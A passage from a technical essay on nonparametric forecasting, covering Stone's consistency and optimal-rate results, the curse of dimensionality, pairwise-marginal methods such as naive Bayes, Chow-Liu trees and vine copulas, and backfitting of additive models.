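Setting k to the square root of n, for example, meets both conditions. The proof requires only that Y has a finite variance and that the method handles ties in distance properly. The conditional mean may have jumps, the inputs may be discrete or continuous, and the noise may have any shape. Statisticians call this property universal consistency. Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (1994), in *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates*, describe Stone's two conditions as the best possible.

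The argument is simple when m is continuous. As k/n shrinks, even the k-th nearest case approaches x, so the bias disappears. The noise averages out because k grows.

For a general m, we can choose a continuous function f whose average squared difference from m is as small as we like. Local averages of f converge to f, so only the difference between f and m could keep local averages of m from converging to m. That difference might be large for a few unusual cases, and if those cases were neighbours of many others, they would make a large share of the forecasts inaccurate.

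Each case has only a limited influence, because it can be among the k nearest neighbours of only a limited number of other cases. With two inputs, the plane around a case can be cut into six wedges of 60 degrees. If two other cases lie in the same wedge, the one further from the centre is closer to the other than to the centre. The central case can therefore be among the k nearest neighbours of only the k innermost cases in each wedge, or 6k in total. In higher dimensions, cones replace the wedges, and their number depends on d but not on n. The difference between f and m therefore adds little to the error.

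Stone's theorem applies to any local average whose weights meet five conditions, which Györfi lists. In the limit, the weights must add up to one, nearly all the weight must fall on cases close to x, and each weight must become negligible. The sum of the absolute weights must also stay below a fixed limit, and no case may have too much influence on average. Partition estimates meet these conditions if the cells shrink while their number grows more slowly than n. Spiegelman and Sacks proved universal consistency for kernel estimates in *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression* (1980), and Luc Devroye and Terry Wagner proved it independently in the same year. The bandwidth must satisfy h → 0 and nh^d → ∞, so the region around x shrinks but still contains more and more cases.

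These results are about averages over possible samples. Devroye and colleagues later showed that if k also grows faster than log n, the nearest-neighbour estimate converges with probability one, so a forecaster can expect it to work on the one growing data set they have.

None of these theorems gives the sample size needed for an accurate estimate. Györfi notes that for any estimator, convergence can be arbitrarily slow for some distributions. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and m(x) is 1 if the sixth decimal digit of x is odd and 0 if it is even. A thousand evenly spread cases are about 0.001 apart, so the neighbours of x have unrelated sixth digits and the local average stays near one half. Local averaging works only when the neighbours are less than a millionth apart, which takes far more than a million cases. If m depends on the twelfth digit instead, no data set of ordinary size is large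 enough. To guarantee a rate of convergence, we have to restrict how quickly m can change.

### The curse of dimensionality

The condition nh^d → ∞ means that the number of cases needed grows with the number of inputs. With h = 0.1 and ten inputs, h^d is one ten-billionth, so the forecaster needs tens of billions of cases before a typical group contains more than a few.

The name "curse of dimensionality" comes from work on planning. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied decisions made in many stages, such as how much stock a shop should order each week. The direct method is to list every possible sequence of decisions and choose the best. Ten stages with ten options each give ten billion sequences. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, noted that listing them all could sometimes strain even the computers of the time.

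Bellman instead proposed calculating the best next decision for every state the system could be in. This works well when one or two numbers describe the state. But when the state has many variables, the table of states grows just as the list of sequences did. In the preface to a 1956 technical report, and again in his 1957 book on the subject, he called this difficulty the curse of dimensionality.

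Statisticians use "the curse of dimensionality" to describe how the number of cases that a local average requires increases as the number of variables grows. One hundred points cover the interval from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.01. Covering a unit square at the same spacing takes 10,000 points, and covering a unit cube in ten dimensions takes 10²⁰.

A forecaster who cannot collect more cases must widen the groups. Suppose that each of d inputs lies between 0 and 1 and that the cases spread evenly over all combinations. A cube with side s then contains a share s^d of the cases, so a cube that contains 1% of them has side 0.01^(1/d). This side is 0.63 with ten inputs and 0.79 with twenty. Cases grouped as similar can therefore differ by most of the range of every input.

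This would damage the forecast even if the conditional mean were very simple. Suppose m(x) equals the first input and the other inputs are irrelevant. A forecaster who does not know this averages over a cube of side s around x that contains 1% of the cases, moving the cube inwards when x is near an edge. With twenty inputs, if the first input is 0, the cube spans 0 to 0.79 in that input, and the forecast is about 0.40 when it should be 0. Over all x, the bias removes a fraction s³ of the variance that the inputs could explain.

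| Number of inputs | Side of a cube containing 1% of cases | Explainable variance lost to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 87% |

With 1,000 cases, each cube contains about ten, so noise adds a further 10% of the MMSE. A linear forecast with twenty inputs, fitted to the same 1,000 cases, would have an excess error of only about 2% of the MMSE, because the conditional mean in this example is linear.

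Averaging over the nearest neighbours instead of the cases in a cube does not help much. In many dimensions, the squared distance between two cases is a sum of many separate differences, and such sums vary little relative to their size. With 100 evenly spread inputs and 1,000 cases, the nearest neighbour is typically about 80% as far away as an average case.

### The best possible rate for smooth functions

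Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, settled whether a better method than local averaging could avoid the curse when the conditional mean m is smooth. He measured smoothness by a number p, which requires that near any point some polynomial approximates m with an error of at most a constant times h^p at distance h. A function with a bounded slope has p = 1. If its second derivatives are also bounded, we can take p = 2, because the gap between the function and a straight line (or flat surface) grows at most with the square of the distance.

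Stone proved that the best achievable squared error at a point shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

This is a minimax rate. Some estimator achieves it for every function in the class, and no estimator can make the largest error over the class shrink faster. Such a lower bound must concern the worst case, because an estimator that always outputs one particular function has no error if that function is m. In *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, Stone (1982) proved that the same rate holds for the average squared error over a region. For the largest error in the region, the rate is slower by a logarithmic factor.

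A refinement of the local average achieves the rate. The forecaster fits a polynomial by least squares to the cases within a radius h of x and uses its value at x as the estimate. The polynomial's degree is the largest whole number below p. If p is at most 1, the polynomial is a constant and the estimate is a plain local average. If p = 2, the estimate is a local linear fit.

The squared bias is now at most a multiple of h^(2p), while the variance is still proportional to 1/(nh^d). The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2p+d)), which makes each n^(−2p/(2p+d)). For p = 1 this is the rate n^(−2/(d+2)) from the trade-off above, so plain averages are already optimal when we know only that the function's slope is limited.

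### Why no method can do better

To prove the lower bound, Stone compared two conditional means that differ only by a small bump around x. If no method can detect the bump from n cases, no method can estimate m(x) with an error much smaller than the bump's height.

Let the bump have width h. A function of smoothness p cannot rise much higher than h^p within that width, so we give the bump that height. Only the cases under the bump, roughly nh^d of them, contain any information about it. Each of their outcomes is higher by up to h^p if the bump exists, but noise with a standard deviation of, for example, 1 obscures the difference. The strength of the evidence is the number of informative cases times the squared height:

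nh^d × h^(2p) = nh^(2p+d).

If h = n^(−1/(2p+d)), this equals 1 for every n, so the bump gets smaller as the data grow but stays equally hard to detect.

For example, with p = 2, ten inputs and ten million cases, h is 0.32, the bump has a height of 0.1, and about 100 cases lie under it. The average of 100 outcomes has a standard error of 0.1, the same as the height of the bump. If the noise is Gaussian and the two possibilities are equally likely in advance, even the best test is wrong about 31% of the time.

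Any estimate of m(x) can serve as such a test if we decide that the bump exists whenever the estimate is more than halfway up it. This decision is wrong only if the estimate misses m(x) by at least half the bump's height. So every estimator must miss by 0.05 or more in about 31% of samples for at least one of the two functions. The squared error in the worse case is therefore at least some fraction, independent of n, of h^(2p), which equals n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

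Stone makes this argument for many kinds of noise, including yes/no outcomes and counts, by showing that the log-likelihood ratio between the two functions stays bounded as n grows. A similar argument works for the error over a region if we fill the region with separate bumps and let each one be present or absent. In the example, about 100,000 bumps fit, and there are too few data near each one to tell reliably whether it is present.

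### How many cases the rate implies

If we set all constants to one, the number of cases needed for an excess error of 0.01 follows from solving n^(−2p/(2p+d)) = 0.01:

n = 10^(2 + d/p).

| Number of inputs | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 316 | 158 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 251 |
| 5 | 10 million | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10²² | 10¹² | 1 million |

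With p = 2, every two additional inputs multiply the number of cases needed by ten. Halving the excess error takes 2.4 times as many cases with one input and 64 times as many with twenty.

The constants depend on the noise, the smoothness limit and the number of inputs, so the table shows how the requirement grows but is not a guide to planning a study. The column for p = 5 especially understates the requirement, because Stone's estimator for that smoothness fits a polynomial of degree four, which has 10,626 coefficients when there are twenty inputs. Each local fit needs at least that many cases near x, but few cases are close to any given point in twenty dimensions.

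Noise accounts for only part of the required number of cases. If the outcomes had no noise, so that each case gave the exact value of m at one point, the squared error could shrink at roughly n^(−2p/d). The formula for the number of cases would then be 10^(d/p), which is smaller by a factor of 100. With p = 2 and twenty inputs, that is still ten billion cases, because the function has to be observed in every part of the input space where it might behave differently.

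Extra inputs never raise the MMSE, but they can raise the excess error. With 10,000 cases, p = 2 and constants set to one, the excess error is 0.017 for five inputs and 0.072 for ten. The five extra inputs improve the forecast only if they lower the MMSE by more than 0.055. An analyst with limited data who does not know the shape of m may therefore forecast better by leaving out informative inputs.

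### Estimating the full conditional distribution

A forecaster who wants the probability of every outcome, and not only the mean, has more to estimate from the same data. Dividing each of d inputs into ten ranges gives 10^d cells, each with one mean to estimate. If the outcome is also divided into ten ranges, each cell has nine probabilities to estimate, and the tenth follows because they must add up to one.

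| Number of inputs | Means to estimate | Probabilities to estimate | Cases per cell, from 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 900 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 9 × 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

With five inputs, a million cases leave about ten in each cell. The average of ten cases has a standard error of about a third of the outcome's standard deviation within the cell, so it is a rough estimate of the cell's mean but can be useful. If the true probability that the outcome falls in a given range is 0.1, the estimate of that probability has a standard error of 0.095, which makes it almost worthless. With ten inputs, at least 99.99% of the cells contain no cases, so the forecaster can't estimate the mean or the probability this way.

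Smoothing across neighbouring cells reduces the number of cases needed, but estimating the full distribution still takes more cases than estimating the conditional mean. Stone's 1980 paper also proves the rate n^(−2p/(2p+d)) for estimating a probability density in d variables. With d inputs, the joint density of the inputs and the outcome has d + 1 variables, so d + 1 replaces d in the rate. With ten inputs, p = 2 and constants of one, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 32 million cases for the joint density and 10 million for the conditional mean. Most of the sample size needed for either estimate is due to the number of inputs.

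How much harder it is to estimate the whole distribution than the conditional mean depends on the problem. For a yes/no event they are equally hard, because the conditional mean determines the whole distribution. At the other extreme, if Y is pure noise around zero and its spread depends on all the inputs in a complicated way, the conditional mean is zero everywhere, but the distribution is as hard to estimate as any.

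### When the worst case does not apply

Stone's bound is the largest error over all functions of a given smoothness, and the functions that produce it have small bumps in unpredictable places. The actual conditional mean in a forecasting problem may be much easier to estimate. For example, the function used above, which equals the first input, is as smooth as a function can be, and a straight-line fit recovers it from a few hundred cases even with twenty inputs.

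The bound also relies on Stone's assumption that the density of the inputs near x lies between two positive limits, so the cases fill all d dimensions. Real inputs often vary together. Twenty thermometers in one room give twenty inputs, but their readings lie close to a single line in twenty-dimensional space. A group of radius h around a point on that line contains a number of cases proportional to nh, not nh²⁰, so a local average behaves almost as if there were one input. Azadkia cites a 2011 result by Samory Kpotufe that nearest-neighbour forecasts adapt to this local dimension if the forecaster chooses k separately for each x.

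The exponent 2p/(2p + d) depends only on d/p, the ratio of the number of inputs to the smoothness. A function of twenty inputs with p = 20 can therefore be estimated at the same rate as a function of one input with p = 1. But few forecasters have grounds to assume that twenty derivatives exist and stay small, and the polynomial fits that would exploit them have far too many coefficients to estimate.

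Assumptions about the form of m are usually more practical. If m is a sum of functions of single inputs, or a composition of simple functions that each take a few inputs, a bump at one point in twenty-dimensional space also changes the function in many other places, where it can be detected from other cases. The lower-bound argument no longer applies as it stands, and a method designed for that form can converge faster. But if m does not have the assumed form, the method has an excess error that more data cannot remove.

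## Approximating a joint distribution by pairs of variables, from 1968

Local averaging fails with twenty inputs because most combinations of input values never occur in the data. A given pair of values occurs much more often than a given combination of all twenty. If we divide every variable into ten ranges, a table for two variables has 100 cells, so 10,000 cases average 100 per cell, however many other variables there are. Twenty inputs and an outcome form 210 pairs, and we can use the same 10,000 cases to fill all 210 tables.

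Several methods therefore estimate the distributions of two variables at a time, the pairwise marginals, and use them to build a joint distribution of the inputs and the outcome. The forecast is the conditional mean of this joint distribution. Many joint distributions can share the same pairwise marginals, so each method also needs an assumption to select one.

### Naive Bayes

The simplest assumption is that the inputs are independent of one another among cases with the same outcome. For a yes/no outcome, Bayes's theorem then gives

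P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = P(Y=1)/P(Y=0) × P(x₁|Y=1)/P(x₁|Y=0) × … × P(x_d|Y=1)/P(x_d|Y=0).

The forecaster starts from the overall odds of the event and multiplies them by one likelihood ratio for each input. Each ratio comes from the joint distribution of that input and the outcome. With d binary inputs, the method needs only 2d + 1 probabilities. Statisticians call it naive Bayes because it assumes the inputs are independent given the outcome, which is rarely true.

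When inputs overlap, naive Bayes counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5, and a positive signal is three times as likely when the event will happen as when it won't. After a positive signal, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 0.75. Suppose the data contain this signal twice, under two names. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 3 for each copy, which gives odds of 9 to 1 and a forecast of 0.90. The second copy adds no information, so the true probability is still 0.75. With five copies, the forecast would be 0.996.

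If the signal is positive before 75% of events and 25% of non-events, the lowest possible Brier score is 0.1875. Forecasts from two copies of the signal always miss the true probability by 0.15, which raises the score by 0.0225, or 12%. As the number of copies grows, the score approaches 0.25, the same as a forecaster with no information gets by always stating 0.5. The forecast stays on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability, so a yes-or-no answer is unaffected in this example. When the data also contain other signals, however, the copies can outweigh better evidence.

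### Dependence trees

In 1968 Chow and Liu, in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, relaxed the independence assumption by letting each variable depend on one other. Their approximation to the joint distribution P is

P_t(x) = P(x₁|x_j(1)) × P(x₂|x_j(2)) × …,

where j(i) is the variable on which variable i depends. One variable, the root, depends on none. If we draw a line between each variable and the one it depends on, the lines form a tree, which connects all the variables without any loops.

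The full joint distribution of 20 binary variables has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 free probabilities. A tree has only 39, one for the root and two for each of the other 19 variables. But there are 20¹⁸ possible trees on 20 variables, or about 2.6 × 10²³, which is too many to compare individually.

Chow and Liu found the best tree without listing the others. They measured the distance from P to P_t by the average of log(P(x)/P_t(x)) under P, now known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. We can write P_t(x) as the product of all the single-variable probabilities, multiplied by one ratio for each line in the tree:

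P(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (P(xᵢ)P(xⱼ)).

The average logarithm of this ratio is the mutual information I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), which is zero if the two variables are independent and positive otherwise. Therefore

divergence of the tree = divergence under full independence − sum of I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) over the lines.

The first term on the right is the same for every tree, so the closest tree is the one whose lines have the greatest total mutual information. Joseph Kruskal's spanning-tree algorithm finds it quickly. For 20 variables, the analyst sorts the 190 pairs from highest to lowest mutual information and accepts each pair in turn unless it would close a loop. In Chow and Liu's example with four binary variables, the accepted lines have mutual information of 0.189, 0.079 and 0.005, and the divergence is 0.094, compared with 0.364 under independence.

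If the outcome is one of the variables in the tree, the forecast depends only on the inputs directly joined to it, and the naive Bayes formula applies to those inputs. This solves the problem of the duplicated signal. The two copies have the highest mutual information of any pair, so the algorithm joins them first. It can then join only one of them to the outcome, because joining both would close a loop. The forecast is therefore 0.75, the correct value.

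Analysts can also fit a separate tree to the inputs for each value of the outcome. This can represent more relationships but takes more data, because it uses the joint distribution of two inputs and the outcome. Chow and Liu did this with about 19,000 numerals that four department store inventory clerks had handwritten in their normal work. They described each numeral by 96 binary measurements, fitted ten trees to 6,947 numerals and tested them on the other 12,000.

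| Assumption about the measurements within each numeral | Test numerals misread |
|---|---|
| Independent (naive Bayes) | 0.901% |
| Each depends on the one before it in the list | 0.829% |
| Best tree | 0.417% |

An arbitrary tree was only slightly better than assuming independence, so nearly all of the improvement came from choosing the right pairs. Chow and Liu noted that pairs might allow even lower error rates, since their algorithm finds the closest distribution, not the one with the fewest recognition errors.

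The algorithm needs far more data when the true distribution is not a tree. Bhattacharyya, Price and Gayen (2020), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu*, studied how many cases are needed to find a tree whose divergence is within ε of the lowest possible. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about v/ε cases are enough for v variables with a few possible values each if the true distribution is a tree. If it is not, any method needs at least on the order of v²/ε² cases. With 20 variables, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to one, that is 200 cases for a tree and 40,000 otherwise.

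### Vine copulas

A tree on v variables uses only v − 1 pairs. A vine copula uses all of them, by adding further trees whose pairs are conditional on other variables. The method is mainly for continuous variables and separates each variable's own distribution from the way the variables depend on one another. To do this, we replace each value x by F(x), the share of cases at or below it. For two variables,

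f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) f₂(x₂) × c₁₂(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)).

The function c₁₂ is the copula density. It gives the factor by which a combination of two values is more or less common than it would be under independence. For three variables, the factorisation is

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(x₁) f₂(x₂) f₃(x₃) × c₁₂(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)) × c₂₃(F₂(x₂), F₃(x₃)) × c₁₃;₂(F(x₁|x₂), F(x₃|x₂); x₂).

The last factor describes how X₁ and X₃ depend on each other among cases with the same x₂, and F(x₁|x₂) is the rank of x₁ among those cases. If X₃ is the outcome, we can divide the joint density of all three variables by that of X₁ and X₂ to get the conditional density of X₃, f₃ × c₂₃ × c₁₃;₂. The forecast is the mean of this density.

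The factorisation is exact, but it doesn't by itself make estimation easier. The x₂ after the semicolon means that the dependence between X₁ and X₃ can vary with x₂, so the last factor is still a function of three variables. The simplifying assumption is that c₁₃;₂ is the same function for every x₂. Each copula density then has only two arguments, and a distribution of ten variables needs 45 such densities. Gaussian distributions satisfy the assumption, because the correlation between two Gaussian variables given a third does not depend on the third's value.

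Nagler (2024) points out in *Simplified vine copula models* that this assumption applies only to the conditional pairs in the chosen factorisation, which is often misunderstood. The same distribution can satisfy it when we condition on X₂ but not when we condition on X₃. The usual way to choose the pairs resembles Chow and Liu's algorithm. The analyst joins the most strongly dependent variables first, then repeats the procedure on the conditional pairs, hoping that little dependence remains once the conditioning sets are large.

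Nagler and Czado (2016), in *Evading the curse of dimensionality in nonparametric density estimation with simplified vine copulas*, proved that the assumption removes the number of variables from the rate of convergence. If the copula densities have smoothness p, the squared error of the estimated joint density can shrink as

n^(−2p/(2p+2)).

This is Stone's rate for a density of two variables. With p = 2 and all constants set to one, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes 1,000 cases, compared with 10 million for a general density of ten variables. The actual constants are not one, and errors in the early trees carry over into the later ones, but the exponent does not get worse as variables are added.

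If the assumption is false, the estimate converges to the wrong density. To find out how much this matters, Nagler and Czado simulated samples of 200 to 5,000 cases from three kinds of distribution. They compared the vine estimate with an ordinary kernel estimate of the whole density, which converges to the true density. They measured error as the total absolute difference between the estimated and true densities.

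| True distribution | 3 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (assumption holds) | Vine better | Vine almost twice as accurate | Vine almost three times as accurate |
| Gumbel copula (assumption fails) | Vine slightly worse | Vine better | Vine better, by almost a factor of two at 5,000 cases |
| Conditional correlations run from 1 to −1 (assumption fails badly) | Vine worse | Vine worse | Vine better |

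In the third distribution, the conditional correlations average zero, so a simplified vine cannot represent how the variables depend on one another. With ten variables, the vine still had a smaller error than the kernel estimate, but this is a low standard because a ten-dimensional kernel estimate from 5,000 cases is so noisy. The simulations also measured errors in the whole density, while a forecaster judged on squared error needs only the conditional mean.

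A model can give the right conditional mean even when the simplifying assumption is wrong. Nagler gives the example Y = X₁ + X₂ε, where X₁, X₂ and ε are independent standard Gaussian variables. The correlation between Y and X₁ is close to 1 when X₂ is near zero and much lower when X₂ is large, so the assumption fails. But the conditional mean is X₁, and a simplified Gaussian model with the same covariances gives exactly this forecast. The model is wrong about the range of likely outcomes, because it leaves out the effect of X₂ on the size of the noise.

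### The least predictable distribution with the given pairs

Naive Bayes, trees and simplified vines all assume that some form of dependence is absent. Farnia, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum HGR Correlation Principle*, proposed a more cautious choice. From all joint distributions with the observed pairwise marginals, they select the one with the smallest maximal correlation between the inputs X and the outcome Y. As before, this is the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y.

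For a yes/no outcome Y, the square of the maximal correlation is the ceiling R². Any function of a two-valued variable is a rescaling of it, so transforming Y cannot raise the correlation. The principle therefore selects the joint distribution with the highest MMSE, the one in which the outcome is hardest to predict.

Searching through all joint distributions would be impossible with many inputs, but additive forecasts provide a shortcut. An additive forecast has the form s₁(X₁) + … + s_d(X_d), where each term is a function of one input. Its expected squared error contains averages of Y², of Y·sᵢ(Xᵢ) and of sᵢ(Xᵢ)·sⱼ(Xⱼ). None of these involves more than two variables, so the error is the same for every joint distribution with the given pairwise distributions. An analyst can find γ, the smallest error an additive forecast can have, by ordinary least squares after replacing each input with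 0/1 variables, one for each of its possible values.

The best additive forecast has error γ under every joint distribution with these pairs, so for all of them the MMSE is at most γ and the ceiling R² is at least 1 − γ/Var(Y). Farnia and colleagues proved that some distribution with these pairs reaches this bound if and only if one of them has an additive conditional mean. This holds whenever the fitted forecast lies between 0 and 1 for every combination of inputs. The additive forecast is then the conditional mean of the least predictable distribution.

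The forecast's expected squared error is γ whichever joint distribution is true. No other forecast based on the pairs can guarantee a smaller error, because γ is the MMSE under the least predictable distribution. Linear forecasts have the same guarantee when only covariances are known, for the same reason. Farnia and colleagues show that the Gaussian distribution has the smallest maximal correlation of all distributions with given means and covariances.

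The bound is not always reached. Farnia and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs:

| X₁ | X₂ | Share of cases | True probability that Y = 1 | Best additive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

One of the additive forecasts is an impossible probability of 1.1, which shows that the condition fails. These pairwise marginals fully determine the joint distribution, because they imply that P(0,0,0) + P(1,1,1) is zero. Neither probability can be negative, so both are zero, which fixes all the others. Least squares does not use all of this information, but its error is only slightly higher than the MMSE, at 0.1775 against 0.175.

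*Discrete Rényi Classifiers* (Razaviyayn, Farnia and Tse, 2015) turns the forecast into a randomized yes-or-no decision rule. If the forecast probability is p, the rule gives yes with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). When the additive condition holds, its worst-case error rate over all joint distributions with the given pairwise distributions is at most twice the lowest worst-case rate achievable by any rule. For the simpler rule of choosing the likelier outcome, the paper proves a weaker bound, a factor of four.

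### An outcome that no pair can predict

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent tosses of a fair coin, scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let Y = X₁X₂. The four possible cases are equally likely.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Y is +1 half the time whether X₁ is +1 or −1, so Y is independent of X₁. By the same argument, it is independent of X₂. All three pairs are independent, so the pairwise marginals are the same as those of three unrelated coin tosses, for which the best forecast is always zero and the expected squared error is 1. But someone who knows both inputs can calculate Y without error, so the MMSE is zero and the ceiling R² is one.

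A forecaster who has only the pairwise marginals can't tell these two situations apart, even with unlimited data. Every likelihood ratio in naive Bayes is one, and every pair in Chow and Liu's algorithm has zero mutual information. The best additive forecast is zero, and γ equals the whole variance of Y. The guarantee of Razaviyayn and colleagues rules nothing out, because the lowest worst-case error rate is 50% and twice that is 100%.

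Simplified vines fail on a continuous version of the example. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let U₃ be the fractional part of U₁ + U₂. Each pair is independent, but any two of the variables determine the third. Given U₂, U₁ determines U₃, but the relationship between them changes with U₂. A simplified vine that replaces these relationships with their average treats U₁ and U₃ as independent given U₂.

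Approximations that use larger groups of variables still fail when Y is the product of enough coins. Separate trees for Y = +1 and Y = −1 solve the two-coin example, because X₁ and X₂ are always equal in one group and always opposite in the other. But if Y is the product of three coins, every pair of inputs is independent within each group, so these trees fail too. In general, if Y is the product of d coins, any d of the d + 1 variables are independent, and the dependence appears only in the full joint distribution.

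### How often pairs are enough

The pairs are useless in the coin example only because the coins are exactly fair. If each coin comes up heads 60% of the time, the best additive forecast of the product has an R² of 0.08. At 80% heads, the R² is 0.53. The highest possible R² is one in both cases, so the pairs still miss much of what could be predicted.

The pairwise forecasts of Razaviyayn and colleagues did well on real data. The researchers tested several methods on five public data sets with yes/no outcomes, training on 70% of the cases and averaging over 100 random splits. The table shows the percentage of the remaining cases that each method got wrong. Tree-augmented naive Bayes lets each input depend on the outcome and one other input. The last column applies the pairwise method after replacing the inputs with pairs of inputs, so it also uses the joint distribution of two inputs and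 the outcome.

| Data set | Pairwise, likelier outcome | Pairwise, random rule | Tree-augmented naive Bayes | Support vector machine | Pairs of inputs, likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 17 | 21 | 18 | 22 | 16 |
| Credit | 13 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Chess endgames | 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| DNA promoters | 6 | 16 | 44 | 9 | 3 |
| Votes in Congress | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The extra information in the last column halved the errors for DNA promoters, but on the other data sets it made little difference or increased the errors. Choosing the more likely outcome has a weaker guarantee than the random rule, but it did better on all five data sets. The worst case that the random rule protects against therefore did not describe these data well.

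Five data sets are too few to show that hidden joint effects are rare. Such effects are also hard to find by accident. Analysts who choose inputs by how strongly each one alone is related to the outcome would discard both coins before fitting any model.

Research on vines provides more evidence, though about the simplifying assumption rather than forecasts. Nagler and Czado guessed in 2016 that extreme violations were unlikely in real data, but there were no general tests at the time. Nagler's later review lists studies from before and after 2016 that checked the assumption on particular data sets. The dependence between twins' birth weights changes with the length of the pregnancy, and the dependence between male and female life expectancy changes with a country's GDP. Researchers also found violations in data on concrete and on chemicals in water, but none for systolic and diastolic blood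 pressure given cholesterol, or in three sets of financial time series. Nagler adds that researchers often chose the data to illustrate a new test, so the list does not show how common violations are.

According to Nagler, the simplifying assumption has divided specialists, mostly in private. Referees have rejected papers on the limits of simplified vines for using "unrealistic toy examples", and have rejected papers that use simplified vines on the grounds that the assumption is dangerous. Nagler disagrees with both objections. Extreme examples show what can go wrong, and even a small error in a probability can be disastrous if the event is rare and costly, but the alternatives also have errors. In one simulation that strongly violated the assumption, the fitted simplified vine had a divergence of 0.67 from the true distribution, while a competing model that does not make the assumption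 had 0.89.

Using only pairs of variables biases the estimate, but can still reduce its total error by making it less noisy. This advantage shrinks as data accumulate, because the noise falls and the bias does not. Simplified vines remain in use, and *Non-Parametric Mutual Information Estimation with Vine Copulas* (2026) describes their simplifying assumption as generally an approximation.

*Calibrating simplified vine copulas with a noise contrastive estimation approach* (Kraus, Huk and Czado, 2026) presents a method for measuring and correcting the bias. The method fits a simplified vine, generates artificial cases from it and trains a small neural network to distinguish these from the real cases. If the vine were correct, the network could do no better than chance. Where it does better, its output determines how much to raise or lower the vine's density.

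For seven measurements of 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish, the correction raised the average log-likelihood only from 10.19 to 10.27, and the uncorrected vine scored better on standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. For ten measurements of 19,020 simulated telescope images, the correction raised the average log-likelihood from 6.74 to 7.14, and the corrected model scored better on the same criteria. A difference of 0.40 means the corrected density is typically about 1.5 times as high at the observed cases.

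Nagler and Czado had used the same telescope data in 2016 to separate gamma rays from background particles. They fitted one vine to each group on two-thirds of the data and used Bayes's theorem to classify the rest. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the vines detected 65% of the gamma rays and kernel estimates detected 57%. An earlier study had tried 14 other methods on these data, including neural networks. None had a higher average detection rate than the vines at false alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, and only random forests did slightly better at 10% and 20%.

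These two results are compatible. Kraus and colleagues fitted a single vine to both groups together, and a mixture of two populations can violate the simplifying assumption even if each population satisfies it. A classifier also needs only the ratio of the two densities, so errors that affect both in the same way cancel.

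## Forecasts built one variable or one direction at a time, from 1981

The best additive forecast depends only on the pairwise marginals, but a forecaster can also fit it directly to the data without building a joint distribution first. The additive model approximates the conditional mean by a constant plus one curve for each input:

m(x) ≈ c + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

Each curve averages zero over the cases, so c is the overall mean. If every curve is a straight line, the forecast is linear. Because each curve has only one input, the forecaster doesn't need past cases that resemble the present one in all d inputs. From 1981, statisticians also fitted curves to weighted sums of the inputs, where each set of weights defines a direction in the input space.

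### Backfitting

A simple alternative is to make a separate forecast from each input and add or average them, but both methods give the inputs the wrong weight when they are partly correlated. Let X₁ and X₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let their correlation be 0.5, and let Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise. The best forecast from X₁ alone is 1.5X₁, because X₂ is 0.5X₁ on average. Likewise, the best forecast from X₂ alone is 1.5X₂. The average of the two forecasts is 0.75(X₁ + X₂), which is too small and has an excess error of 0.19. Their sum is 1.5(X₁ + X₂), which is too large and has an excess error of 0.75. Adding would be correct if the inputs were independent, and averaging would be correct if they were identical.

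Backfitting estimates the curves together. If we knew every curve except f_j, we could subtract the known ones from the outcome:

R_j = Y − c − (sum of f_k(X_k) over all k other than j).

If the model is correct, the average of this partial residual among cases with the same X_j is f_j(X_j), which any one-dimensional local average can estimate. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, describe the full procedure. The analyst sets all the curves to zero, smooths the partial residuals against the first input to get a new f₁, uses that curve to compute the partial residuals for the second input, and continues through the remaining inputs. This cycle repeats until the error stops falling.

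In the example, the first step gives f₁ = 1.5X₁, the same as the separate forecast. The second step smooths Y − 1.5X₁ against X₂, which gives 0.75X₂. Later cycles correct both curves.

| Cycle | f₁ | f₂ | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500X₁ | 0.750X₂ | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 1.125X₁ | 0.938X₂ | 0.0117 |
| 3 | 1.031X₁ | 0.984X₂ | 0.0007 |
| Limit | X₁ | X₂ | 0 |

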